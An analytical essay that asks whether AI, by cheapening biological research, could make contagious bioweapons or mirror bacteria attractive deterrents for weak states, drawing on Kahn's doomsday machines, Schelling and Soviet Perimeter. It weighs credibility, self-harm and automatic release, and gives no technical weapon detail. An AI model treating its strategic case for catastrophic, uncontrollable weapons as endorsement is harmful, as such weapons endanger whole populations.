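# Whether AI makes cheap uncontrollable deterrents attractive to weak states

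## The idea of an uncontrollable deterrent and the argument for it

A weak state, as the term is used here, is one that fears invasion, or the overthrow of its government, by an adversary whose conventional and nuclear forces it cannot match. It need not be poor or badly governed. Such a state can look for an ally, give way, or try to deter an attack by convincing the adversary that it would lose more than it gained. States have mostly relied for deterrence on weapons that they can direct at an enemy and hold back until they choose to use them. An uncontrollable deterrent would be a weapon, such as a contagious disease, whose harm the state could not confine to its enemy or could not stop once it had begun. Some writers have recently returned to the idea because artificial intelligence (AI) might make such weapons much cheaper to develop.

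The 2026 war against Iran illustrates the fear that drives such thinking. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February and quickly killed much of the country's leadership. DW's *North Korea watches and learns as US attacks Iran* (2026) reported that analysts expected North Korea to conclude that a government that keeps its nuclear weapons survives, because Washington would have to risk nuclear war to topple it. Kapoor's *North Korea's Kim Jong Un doubles down on nuclear program* (2026) reported that Kim Jong Un, the North Korean leader, told parliament in March that current events show "what the true guarantee of a state's existence and peace is". A commentary from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, adds that Pyongyang believes Washington attacked Iran in both 2025 and 2026 while diplomacy was still under way. If so, North Korea will trust American promises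 less than it did before.

Much of this is outsiders' inference about a closed government, but the contrast between the two countries is real. Iran had stayed within reach of a bomb without building one, a strategy that 38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea's Nuclear and Missile Forces* (2026) judged a clear failure. An uncontrollable weapon might appeal to a state in Iran's position, with no bomb and perhaps no prospect of getting one.

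### How deterrence works

Deterrence by denial prevents an attack by making it unlikely to achieve its aim, while deterrence by punishment does so by threatening harm in return. The political scientist Glenn Snyder gave an early statement of this distinction in *Deterrence by denial and punishment* (1959). RAND's *Deterring Russia and Iran*, for example, treats the ability to reinforce a threatened area quickly as a signal of denial, and extra strike forces as a signal of punishment. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) points out that denial can work before any fighting starts, because a potential attacker takes it into account beforehand.

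A state can threaten punishment without exotic weapons. In 1994 the United States held back from destroying North Korea's nuclear programme, and 38 North attributes this to the North's ability to inflict massive damage on nearby Seoul with conventional artillery, and perhaps chemical weapons. The artillery threatened the city but could not have kept American aircraft away from a reactor.

The economist Thomas Schelling called this capacity the power to hurt. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, he argued that it can coerce victims only if they expect the harm and can avoid it by complying. Someone who expects to die whatever they do has no reason to comply. A threat therefore includes an assurance, for example that a state will not be harmed if it stays on its side of the border.

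Whether punishment deters also depends on credibility and assured retaliation. Credibility is how far the other side believes that a threat would be carried out. Schelling's example is the American threat to destroy Soviet society after a surprise attack. A hundred million Soviet deaths would be appalling, but inflicting them afterwards would not stop the attack, so an adversary may wonder whether anyone would carry out the threat. Assured retaliation is the ability to inflict unacceptable damage even after being struck first. North Korea's ability to do this relies on road-mobile missile launchers that hide in the field. Israel and the United States say they destroyed hundreds of Iran's mobile launchers in 2025 and 2026, and 38 North expects Pyongyang to review its own practice as a result.

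Why would a weak state lean towards punishment in the first place? Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, answers with a simple game. A defender divides a fixed military capacity between denial and punishment. An aggressor sees the division and decides whether to fight. The aggressor stays at peace if

(benefit from winning × probability of winning) − cost of fighting < payoff from the status quo.

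Denial lowers the aggressor's probability of winning, and punishment raises the harm it suffers from fighting. If *D* is the defender's denial capability and *E* the aggressor's, the defender wins a war with probability *D*ᵏ / (*D*ᵏ + *E*ᵏ), where *k* is greater than one. A small army facing a large one therefore has almost no chance of winning, and the first units of spending on denial barely improve it. Each unit of punishment, by contrast, adds the same harm to the aggressor however weak the defender is.

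In Nakao's numerical example, *k* is 3 and the aggressor's strength is 2. Victory is worth 5 to the aggressor, defeat is worth −5, and each unit of punishment lowers its payoff by 2. A defender with a capacity of 1 that puts everything into denial wins one war in nine, which cuts the aggressor's expected payoff from fighting from 5 to about 3.9. Putting everything into punishment cuts it to 3. For a defender with a capacity of 2, which equals the aggressor's strength, denial is more effective, cutting the payoff to 0, while punishment cuts it only to 1. Denial becomes the better choice at a capacity of about 1.5, and above roughly 2.9 the defender does best with a mixture of the two. Nakao places North Korea in the lowest of these three ranges, Germany, Italy and Japan in the middle one, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council in the highest.

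This is decent support for the claim that a weak state needs a way to punish, but not for the claim that any punishment will do. The defender in the game scores one if peace holds and zero if it does not, so a threat that would also ruin the defender counts the same as one that would leave it untouched. The game also assumes that punishment follows once war breaks out, which an adversary might doubt. Nakao also cites empirical work, by Robert Pape and by Monica Toft and Yuri Zhukov, that found denial more effective than punishment.

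### Three failures of control

"Uncontrollable" can mean several things, and the argument changes with the meaning. The law of war already distinguishes two. *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks*, part of a study of customary law by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), separates weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target from weapons whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. Weapons in the first group "strike blindly", as another ICRC text puts it, or are too inaccurate for the target. For the second group, the study cites effects that are uncontrollable in time and space.

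Applied to deterrence, these legal criteria describe two ways in which a user can fail to control a weapon. A weapon cannot be aimed if its user cannot direct the harm at the enemy and keep it there. It cannot be contained if the harm, once begun, continues or spreads and the user cannot stop it. Lawyers are concerned with protecting civilians, but a strategist must also consider self-harm, the damage that a weapon does to the state that releases it and to that state's allies.

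The third failure lies in how a weapon is fired, and it can affect any weapon. If the weapon's release is automatic, leaders cannot withhold it even if they want to. The extreme case is the doomsday machine imagined by the strategist Herman Kahn, which would destroy humanity without further orders if an enemy crossed a set line.

Automatic release complicates bargaining. Schelling describes latent violence as violence that someone can still withhold or inflict, or that the victim believes they can. A driver who claims the right of way at a crossing threatens a collision, but the threat is useless if nobody is driving the other car. Yet a coming loss of control can strengthen a threat. Schelling quotes Shakespeare's Henry V, who urges the town of Harfleur to surrender while the English soldiers still obey him. An automatic weapon that responds only to an attack lets the adversary avoid retaliation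 by not attacking, but its owner can no longer correct a false alarm or settle a crisis once the weapon has been triggered.

An uncontrollable deterrent is a threatened weapon that has the first or second failure. The third failure can make any weapon more dangerous, but it isn't enough to meet this definition, because a precise missile remains precise when it is wired to an automatic trigger.

### Testing the definition on four weapons

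| Weapon | Can its user aim it? | Can its user contain it? | Can its user withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-contagious disease agent | Partly | Mostly | Yes |
| Contagious disease agent | At the start, if at all | No | Yes, until release |
| Nuclear arsenal | Yes | Mostly, apart from fallout and wider effects | Depends on the command system |
| NotPetya malware | Largely | No | Yes, until release |

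A non-contagious agent such as anthrax ordinarily harms only the people directly exposed to it, whether soldiers or civilians, while a contagious agent spreads from person to person. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) gives figures that suggest the difference in scale. One release of anthrax from a single point caused at least 66 deaths. Japan's biological attacks on Chinese towns during the Second World War caused an average of 330 casualties each, but one set off a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. The distinction is imperfect, because the paper also lists a regional anthrax epidemic with more than 17,000 human cases. The origins of both anthrax episodes are alleged rather than established, so they are better evidence of how the disease can behave than of how a weapon would.

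The Japanese attacks are also the best-known case of biological weapons harming the side that used them. The Carnegie Endowment (2018), a think tank, reports that the attacks are believed to have killed well over a thousand Japanese. The estimates it reports of Chinese deaths range from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand, and none can be verified. The ICRC study cites a US Air Force pamphlet that uses biological weapons as its example of weapons whose effects nobody can limit. An attacker might direct them at a military target, but after launch they escape the attacker's control. Richard Nixon gave a similar reason for renouncing biological weapons in 1969. Biberman recounts in *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* that Nixon spoke of their "potentially uncontrollable consequences" and thought them unreliable as strategic deterrents.

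Nuclear weapons are far more destructive than most biological weapons, but they don't fit the definition well. Their owner chooses the target, and an explosion does not reproduce itself, although fallout crosses borders and a large exchange could harm countries that took no part. A nuclear arsenal can, however, come close to being uncontrollable in its release. 38 North reports that North Korea, worried about strikes on its leaders, has in recent years publicly stressed the robustness and even the "automaticity" of its nuclear retaliation. Automatic retaliation would be a deliberate choice of the third failure, in a weapon that largely avoids the other two.

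NotPetya, a piece of malware that the US and British governments attributed to the Russian military, shows that the second failure can also occur outside biology. It entered Ukrainian companies in June 2017 through a backdoor in widely used accounting software. It then spread without anyone having to click on a bad link and essentially destroyed the data it reached, according to Fortune (2018). Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites an estimate by the security firm ESET that 80% of the damage fell in Ukraine, so by that measure the attack was quite well aimed. But the shipping company Maersk lost $300 million, the drug maker Merck had to borrow vaccine from an American emergency stockpile, and the malware also reached Russia. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" in a statement printed in Government Executive's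 *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018).

There are two reasons for caution about this example. First, some of the spread may have been intended. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) raises the possibility that Russia also meant to hit multinational firms, perhaps to scare them off, though that would not easily explain the infections in Russia. Second, NotPetya was an attack that came without a public warning, and Ukraine could do nothing to avert it, so it is evidence of how self-spreading weapons behave but very weak evidence of whether they deter.

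### The argument in five premises

The argument that AI could draw weak states towards such weapons appears in print mostly as a passing remark. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state programme had directly tried to develop a biological weapon capable of threatening human existence, but thought that the logic of deterrence could create the incentive in a less stable world. The online essay *AI and Cheap Weapons* brings in AI. It supposes that future systems with superhuman skill in biological research could put a catastrophic organism within reach of many more actors, and suggests that rogue governments might want one as "the ultimate fail-deadly deterrent", especially if better-targeted weapons were too hard to get. Spelled out, the reasoning seems to need five premises:

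1. A weak state that fears attack needs a threat of unacceptable harm.
2. An uncontrollable weapon supplies such a threat.
3. The adversary would believe the threat.
4. AI makes the weapon cheap enough for the state to obtain.
5. Nothing else available to the state would serve it better.

If all five hold, uncontrollable weapons become attractive to weak states. The sections that follow test the premises in turn.

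The premises are not independent. The second and third are in tension, because the spread that makes the harm so large also makes it likely to reach the state that releases the weapon, and an adversary can see this. The political scientists Susan Martin and Gregory Koblentz have disagreed about whether biological weapons can deter at all. The fourth and fifth premises are also linked. *AI and Cheap Weapons* predicts that AI will improve drones too, and a state that can afford a weapon it can aim has less use for an uncontrollable one. The fifth premise must also hold despite the political damage from breaking the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). This treaty bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons and, according to ICRC's *1972 Convention on the Prohibition of Biological Weapons*, now binds the vast majority of states.

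The conclusion is about what a state might want to acquire, not what it would be rational to use. In Schelling's account, the power to hurt works best when held in reserve, and a successful threat is one that nobody has to carry out. A government could therefore want a contagious weapon even if it had every reason never to release it. Acquiring one would still carry risks, including an accident or an attack by an adversary that discovered the programme before the weapon was ready. If the government also makes release automatic, acquiring the weapon becomes closer to using it, because the government decides at that point what will happen in a crisis it cannot yet foresee.

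## Doomsday machines and the test of control

Herman Kahn's doomsday machine was a thought experiment about what makes a good deterrent. Kahn, then a strategist at RAND, described it in a 1960 essay for *Arms Control*, a special issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He called his devices "hypothetical (almost caricatured)" and used them to criticise how people talked about real weapons. The essay matters here because it separates two questions that the argument about weak states conflates: whether a weapon would deter an enemy, and whether a government should want it. Kahn thought that a weapon could be an almost perfect deterrent and still be one that no responsible government would buy.

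### Three imaginary devices

Kahn supposed that the United States could spend $10 billion to build a Doomsday Machine, a device that would destroy the earth. It would be buried thousands of feet underground and connected to a computer with sensors all over the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set it off. A Soviet leader who ordered such an attack would kill himself and the whole Soviet population, and no American would have to decide anything.

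That machine deters only an all-out attack. The Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine extends the threat to lesser provocations. Its computer monitors world affairs, and the United States publishes a "Soviet Criminal Code" listing every act that would cause the machine to blow up the world. Kahn expected the Soviet Union to rush to build its own machine and publish its own code. The first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side's machine. He also thought that nobody could define the lesser provocations without ambiguity, so the first disagreement about what the code meant would lead to the world's destruction.

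The Suicide Pact Machine is closer to real policy. Each side keeps forces that can destroy the other, and neither buys effective defences for its own society, so if deterrence fails, both are destroyed. Kahn thought the United States had come very close to adopting this deliberately. In his book of the same year, *On Thermonuclear War*, he called it the Homicide Pact Machine, according to Wohlstetter's summary in *Herman Kahn* (2010). Kahn considered it clearly better for neutral countries than the Doomsday Machine. He also noticed that policy makers talked as if they would rather die by the enemy's weapons than by their own.

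### Five qualities out of six

Kahn wrote that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accident, and controllable. He judged the first two devices likely to beat any existing or proposed weapon on every criterion except the last.

No deterrent could be more frightening than a doomsday machine. It is inexorable because an enemy could hardly destroy it before it went off, and because it is simple enough that people would expect it to work. Automatic release also removes any chance that leaders lose their nerve or take pity, which would answer Schelling's worry that nobody would carry out a retaliation that came too late to prevent the attack. The machine is persuasive because anyone can understand what it does, and it would probably be cheap compared with what the superpowers were already spending. Kahn thought the risk of an accidental or unauthorised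 firing would still be too high to accept, but lower than for missiles and bombers spread over many sites, because the machine had fewer buttons and its weak points were easier to see.

A doomsday machine fails the test of control. Kahn objected that a buyer must also ask what happens if deterrence fails, and that here a failure "will kill too many people, and kill them too automatically". Removing the computer that triggers the machine would make the killing less automatic, but it would not reduce the number of people killed. Kahn also rejected a version that leaders could reliably hold back, arguing that neither the United States nor its allies, and possibly not even the Soviet Union, would spend billions to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world. By this standard, a government's ability to choose when to release a contagious weapon is not enough to make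 the weapon controllable.

If deterrence fails with probability *p*, and a failure kills *N* people, the expected number of deaths is *p* × *N*. A weapon that makes *N* ten times larger lowers expected deaths only if it cuts *p* by more than nine-tenths. Kahn thought the United States and its allies could reluctantly contemplate one or two hundred million deaths in a nuclear war, partly because they considered such a war a remote possibility. But he thought they would not buy a system whose malfunction could kill one or two billion, and that if openly given the choice, they would seriously consider weapons that deterred less well but did less damage when they failed.

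In a passage of the book that Wohlstetter quotes, Kahn suggests that a small risk of utter destruction may deter a nation better than the certainty of lesser damage. But Kahn also writes that a deterrent should not seem too dangerous to the country that owns it, to allies, to neutrals or even to the enemy, who might otherwise decide "better a fearful end than an endless fear". He estimates that perhaps two-thirds of the world's people did not regard the American quarrel with the Soviet Union as theirs.

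Kahn's evidence that governments would refuse such a weapon came from two years of briefings, in which almost everyone rejected the device. The exceptions were some intellectuals, especially scientists and engineers, who in his view cared too much about making deterrence as effective as possible. He also claimed that most decision makers would rather accommodate an enemy to the point of surrender, or run a large risk of surprise attack, than buy a Doomsday Machine. Those are roughly the alternatives that a weak state faces. But his experience came mostly from officials and officers of a superpower that had many other ways to defend itself, so it is poor evidence about a government that has none.

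### The determined non-status quo nation

Kahn expected the superpowers to refuse to build a Doomsday Machine mainly because both were status quo powers. The United States already had a great deal, and the Soviet Union had much and expected to gain more without excessive risk. He was less confident about other countries, which were becoming richer and more technically competent. He guessed that a well-funded project could produce something close to a Doomsday Machine by 1970 for between $10 billion and $100 billion, but many scientists believed the price would fall well below his estimates. Within one to three decades, he wrote, the most important question might be "Would a determined non-status quo nation build one?"

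He had two kinds of country in mind. One was rich and technically advanced but desperate or ambitious enough to gamble everything, like Germany in 1933. He concedes in a note that this is an extreme view of Germany, because "responsible" elements restrained Hitler for much of the period and many of his gambles were hedged. The other kind, for which China was his leading example, had a large economy but such low income per person that it still behaved like a desperate claimant on the world's resources.

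Kahn thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that the leaders of such a country would threaten to annihilate the world unless they got their way. The threat might work if they could inflict the damage gradually. His example was a process that cooled the earth by five degrees a year and that only its owner could reverse. The owner could show resolve without committing suicide, while a Doomsday Machine protected it from attack.

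Kahn thought a different use much more likely. Protected by the machine, the country could be as aggressive as it liked towards its neighbours and threaten a smaller punishment, such as the destruction of two or three cities, against anyone who interfered. Even if the United States could destroy cities in return without setting off the machine, Kahn thought the exchange would finish the American party in power, while the Chinese government would suffer only "serious inconvenience". The owner would never need to threaten doomsday over a border dispute, because the machine would protect its homeland while it fought with other weapons.

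Many weak states lack the ambition this use requires. A government that only wants to survive could value the same protection without planning to attack its neighbours. Its adversaries could not easily tell whether its aims were defensive, and Kahn's analysis suggests that they might act before they knew. He wrote that many people would consider building a Doomsday Machine the greatest provocation short of an attack. He expected the United States to take desperate measures rather than give in if the Soviet Union used one for blackmail. A weak state would have even more reason to fear such measures while its weapon was unfinished.

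Kahn's argument also relied on the time needed to build the machine. He could easily imagine a country in a crisis desperately wishing it had bought one, but the crisis would be over before the country could design and build it. If a state could develop such a weapon quickly, this delay would no longer protect it, and its government would have to resist the temptation when it was most frightened.

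So far the forecast looks partly right about the motive but wrong about the device, since no state is publicly known to have built a Doomsday Machine. Fifty years later, Wohlstetter judged that China had turned out better than Kahn feared, but that Iran, Pakistan and North Korea fit Kahn's description "perfectly". That is one writer's loose judgment, but Pakistan and North Korea did acquire a powerful deterrent. They chose ordinary nuclear weapons, which they can aim. These two cases suggest that a determined state prefers a deterrent it can control when it can get one, but they don't show what a state would do if it couldn't.

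### Kahn's qualities applied to three threats

The table gives rough judgements of how Kahn's list applies to a contagious weapon, to nuclear retaliation large enough to disrupt the world's climate, and to mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made.

| Quality | Contagious weapon | Retaliation causing nuclear winter | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightening | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the warnings are right |
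| Inexorable | Uncertain, because defences may limit the spread | The blast, if the weapons survive; the winter is uncertain | Unknown |
| Persuasive | Hard to demonstrate | The weapons, yes; the winter, less so | No, because they do not exist |
| Cheap | By reputation | No | Unknown |
| Not prone to accident | No | Depends on the command system | No |
| Controllable | Only until release | Leaders can limit the strike but cannot recall the smoke | No |

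A contagious weapon shares the Doomsday Machine's main defect but lacks several of its strengths. Kahn's machine would certainly work, whereas the course of an outbreak depends on how people and governments respond. His machine was also easy to understand and had only a few buttons to guard, while a biological programme is usually secret and a single infected worker could start an outbreak. Kahn's objection that the machine would kill too many people applies less strongly to disease, because most outbreaks would kill far fewer people than a device that destroys the earth. The death toll would depend on the disease, and a government could not be sure of it in advance.

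### Nuclear winter as self-harm

Nuclear winter would give ordinary arsenals one property of the Doomsday Machine, though nobody designed them to have it. According to climate scientists, burning cities would send up soot, and some of it would rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The soot can stay there for years, blocking sunlight, cooling the surface and damaging the ozone layer, so harvests would fall even in countries that took no part in the war.

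Robock and Toon (2012), in *Self-assured destruction*, warned that a war between the United States and Russia could do this even after the reductions planned under New START. An attack by either side could therefore be suicidal. A war in which India and Pakistan each exploded 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs over cities could push temperatures below those of the Little Ice Age. They cited studies that predicted farm output in parts of the United States and China would fall by about 20% for four years.

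In a Suicide Pact, destruction is mutual because the victim retaliates. "Self-assured destruction" would not require retaliation. If the climate scientists are right, soot from the attack may ruin the attacker even if the victim never fires. This would make a Suicide Pact somewhat more like a Doomsday Machine, because each side would suffer from its own weapons as well as the enemy's. Kahn guessed in 1960 that a real Doomsday Machine would probably work through radioactivity or a major change in climate.

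Scientists still disagree about the size of the effect. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) traces the strategic idea to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who argued in the 1980s that even a successful American first strike could threaten the survival of the United States. The physicist Edward Teller replied that the effects were too uncertain to know whether this was true. Ross finds the same division today between university and civilian scientists, who mostly expect severe effects, and scientists at the American weapons laboratories, who doubt them. Researchers largely agree that a lot of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much would get there.

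The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review requested by Congress, proposed four scenarios for future modelling, from a single detonation to an exchange of 2,000 warheads, but did not estimate the outcome of any of them. It stressed that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the explosions to the effects on harvests. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a lecture by Toon, gives a range of estimated deaths in a nuclear war from none to everyone on Earth. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own assessment in 2027.

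The behaviour of governments is better evidence of what states will tolerate than the climate models are. Nuclear powers have kept large arsenals through four decades of warnings about nuclear winter. Some officials may doubt the science, but others have welcomed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Global Risk* reports that military officials have sometimes said that nuclear winter makes their deterrence policies that much more effective. So Kahn's test of control is a weaker barrier in practice than his briefings suggested. Governments will live with a weapon that might ruin them, at least if they bought it for other reasons and can still decide how many to fire. However, no government chose nuclear weapons because they could cause a nuclear winter, whereas a state that adopted a contagious deterrent would be choosing the spread itself.

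### Baum's search for a weapon with limits

In *Winter-Safe Deterrence*, Seth Baum (2015), who studies global catastrophic risk, drew the opposite lesson from nuclear winter. He looked for military forces that could satisfy today's nuclear powers without risking a climatic catastrophe. He proposed a limit of about 50 nuclear weapons worldwide, enough for five to ten countries to keep five to ten each. The figure is deliberately cautious because nobody knows how well societies would cope with the cooling. He then considered other ways to deter attack, including conventional forces, neutron bombs, biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and weapons that disable electrical equipment.

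The two most promising options Baum found for threatening large populations were non-contagious biological weapons, such as anthrax, and neutron bombs exploded at altitude. He favored non-contagious agents because their effects can be controlled, staying mainly local, so they could not cause a global catastrophe. He excluded contagious weapons because they could do as much harm as nuclear winter. He noted that vaccination might limit their spread but would also limit their value as a deterrent. The same is true of anything else that makes a contagious weapon safer for the world.

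Baum acknowledged several drawbacks. A population that expects a biological attack can protect itself, so these weapons work better for surprise attacks than for the retaliation a deterrent depends on. A victim might not know whom to blame. The BWC bans the weapons, and making them respectable could encourage more countries and non-state groups to seek them. Developing the non-contagious kind might also make the contagious kind more likely. He conceded that these dangers together might outweigh the benefit of avoiding a nuclear winter.

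Several specialists objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The article's *Debate Page* lists Gregory Koblentz's reply, "Physics favors deterrence; biology doesn't", which belongs to a wider dispute about whether biological weapons can deter at all. In the *Bulletin*'s "The 'false allure' of biological weapons deterrence" (2015), Brett Edwards, another critic, nevertheless defended Baum against the charge of uncritical advocacy.

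Baum was writing for states that already have nuclear weapons, and his standard was the safety of humanity. A weak state might care much less about that, but it would still have reason to prefer a weapon with limits, because one without them could harm the state itself. Even Baum, one of the few authors willing to consider biological deterrence in public, therefore gives no support to deterrence with contagious weapons.

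### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria would be the closest thing in biology to Kahn's machine. They are hypothetical synthetic organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life. In December 2024, 38 prominent scientists warned of the risks and called for governance and safeguards. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, describe the feared harm as irreversible, affecting people, animals, plants and whole ecosystems at the same time, and say containment and countermeasures would probably fail to stop it. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the analysis in 2025 and supported its main findings. The warning remains a prediction, since nobody has been able to study mirror bacteria directly.

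Cuéllar and colleagues thought mirror organisms were probably at least ten years away, though a concerted effort, perhaps with help from AI, might shorten this. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of ten to 30 years. BBC Science Focus reports the same range and a late 2025 warning from a group of experts that other research might inadvertently make such organisms possible sooner.

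The proposed response is in effect a moratorium on creating the organisms. Cuéllar and colleagues want public and private funders to refuse to pay for research with that goal, and governments to then set firm limits. They see no need to stop work on individual mirror molecules, which may have medical uses. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants scientists to agree on the boundaries with international bodies, including the World Health Organization and the office that supports the BWC. Some scientists who once hoped to create mirror bacteria now agree that nobody should.

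Cuéllar and colleagues come closest to answering whether a state would want mirror bacteria when they compare the problem with the early nuclear age. They write that nuclear weapons gave their owners a strategic advantage, whereas mirror bacteria appear to lack substantial benefits. A guest interviewed for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, likewise expected only minor benefits and weak commercial interest, and thought this made prevention more achievable than with nuclear technology or AI.

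Neither source considers deterrence directly, and a desperate government might see the terror such a weapon causes as a benefit. But it would threaten its own harvests and people as surely as the enemy's, and it would have no way to stop the damage once it began. If the estimates of ten years or more are right, the weapon would also come far too late for a government that fears an attack now.

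## Whether a self-destructive threat can be believed

A government that threatens to release a contagious disease has to persuade its adversary that it would do so. Schelling doubted that a government would retaliate when it was too late to stop an attack. That doubt is even stronger for a contagious disease, which could also spread through the government's own population.

Biological weapons can severely harm the side that uses them. In 1941, one of Japan's attacks on China, apparently with cholera, led to nearly 10,000 cases and 1,700 deaths among Japan's own troops (Pilch and Pomper, 2020, *Asia-Pacific Perspective on Biological Weapons and Nuclear Deterrence in the Pandemic Era*).

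In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) lists four ways to make a costly or irrational threat plausible. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably to carrying out the threat, put up something it will forfeit by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. Forfeits probably wouldn't help much here, because a government that expects to be overthrown has little reason to worry about its reputation. The other three might help. Some leaders might not need any of these techniques, because they expect to die anyway or believe they can protect their own country.

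### Taking the decision out of human hands

Automatic release is the most direct way to make a self-destructive threat believable, because it leaves nobody to change their mind. People do hesitate, as a 1972 command exercise suggests. Soviet leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens and destroy 85% of the country's industry. A general who was present recalled that Leonid Brezhnev "trembled" when asked to push a button, and wanted to be sure it was only an exercise. The account comes from interviews that a Pentagon contractor conducted for a 1995 study, which Burr and Savranskaya made public in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009).

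The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, is the closest real case. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it could not, it passed authority to launch to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker. In this version a person still made the final decision, so Perimeter was closer to pre-delegation than to Kahn's machine.

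Former Soviet officials disagreed about whether a fully automatic version ever entered service. General Danilevich said the Soviets had explored one but abandoned it as too dangerous and unreliable. Several others said the military had deployed the automatic trigger but would have activated it only in a crisis. On either account, Soviet leaders did not want such a system running all the time.

Moscow also kept Perimeter secret. *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2009) takes its headline from the objection in the film *Dr. Strangelove* that a doomsday machine cannot deter anyone who hasn't heard of it. A secret system can help a country retaliate after its leaders are dead, but it doesn't make the threat believable beforehand. North Korea, by contrast, publicly declared in a 2022 law that its nuclear weapons will launch automatically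 if its command and control is endangered, as Bennett (2026) notes in *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat*. Outsiders can't easily check whether the machinery to do this exists.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. They asked 800 members of the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. Some respondents then read that Putin would launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so, and would make the final decision himself. Others read that a computer would make that decision. Respondents who read about the computer put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher, and 20% of them strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 11% of those who read that Putin would decide.

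The effect on credibility also appeared in a second sample of about 1,060 people, who read a version in which the computer no longer made the final decision. It did not appear among 117 members of Parliament, who put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether or not the threat was automatic. But the MPs were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to the public.

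This is modest support for the idea that automation makes a threat more believable, and it is weaker evidence about a disease for two reasons. Respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on, and a weak state could not count on such confirmation. The experiment also limited the threat to "at least one" nuclear weapon, because the researchers thought a threat of massive attack might not be credible, but a contagious weapon has no equivalent of a single warhead.

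The main objection to automatic release is that machines make mistakes. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American strike, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on. A weak state would find it even harder to build a reliable trigger. The sensors in the Soviet Perimeter system were designed to detect nuclear explosions, which are hard to mistake at close range. A weak state's trigger would have to detect the invasion or coup it fears, which might begin with a border clash, an assassination or an air raid, and these events don't always lead to an invasion or coup.

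Pre-delegation avoids some of this by leaving the judgement to subordinates. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated nuclear authority in various circumstances, and Iraq reportedly did something similar with its unconventional weapons in 1991. The adversary then has to worry about frightened or isolated officers as well as a calculating leader. But those officers might refuse, since they and their families would have to live with the disease. According to Burr and Savranskaya, the standard Soviet procedure was to destroy nuclear weapons at sites that NATO was about to overrun, rather than fire them.

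### A threat that leaves something to chance

In "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), Schelling (1980) proposed a way to threaten disaster without promising to cause it. The threatener does something that creates a real risk of disaster, which neither side fully controls. The adversary can end the danger by giving way.

Schelling imagines two mountain climbers tied together. If one threatens to jump unless the other obeys, the other has no reason to believe it, since both would die. But if the first climber moves towards the edge, the chance of a slip rises for both of them, and the second may give in. History News Network has a similar illustration, in which one of the two dances ever closer to a cliff. According to that piece, a threat to drag both people over is not credible, but a threat to take a 60% chance of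 both going over might be. Falling is all or nothing, so the only way to make the threat smaller is to make the fall less likely.

Threatening a risk of disaster suits a contagious weapon better than the other answers do. A state cannot be sure that a small epidemic would stay small, but it can threaten to create a small chance of a large one. The outcome then depends on which side will tolerate more risk. A government fighting for survival may tolerate more than an adversary that would lose little by calling off its attack. Schwartz and Horowitz also describe a school of thought that doubts whether nuclear threats are credible outside self-defence. That doubt would not apply to a weak state's threat, which would be made in self-defence.

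The risk of an accident can deter an adversary only if the adversary notices it. A nuclear power can put its missiles on alert where satellites will see them, but a biological programme is normally secret, and an adversary might want proof that the state had the weapon before worrying about an accident. A state that keeps a contagious weapon also still runs some risk of accidental release after the crisis ends.

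### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that an attacker would gain 10 from a successful attack but lose 1,000 if the defender's weapon got out. It attacks only if

10 > 1,000 × (chance of release).

The attacker is therefore deterred if it believes the risk of release is above 1%. The threat can work even if it is unlikely to come true, because the possible harm is so much larger than the prize.

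The defender loses 50 if the attacker invades and a further 1,000 if the weapon is released. This example assumes that an attack is certain without the weapon, and that with the weapon, an attack carries a 2% chance of release. If deterrence fails, the defender expects to lose 50 + (0.02 × 1,000) = 70. If the threat deters with probability *q*, the expected loss is (1 − *q*) × 70. This is less than the loss of 50 without the weapon only if *q* is above 1 − 50/70, or about 29%. On these figures the threat seems worthwhile, since the attacker needs to believe only that the chance of release is 1%, half the stated risk.

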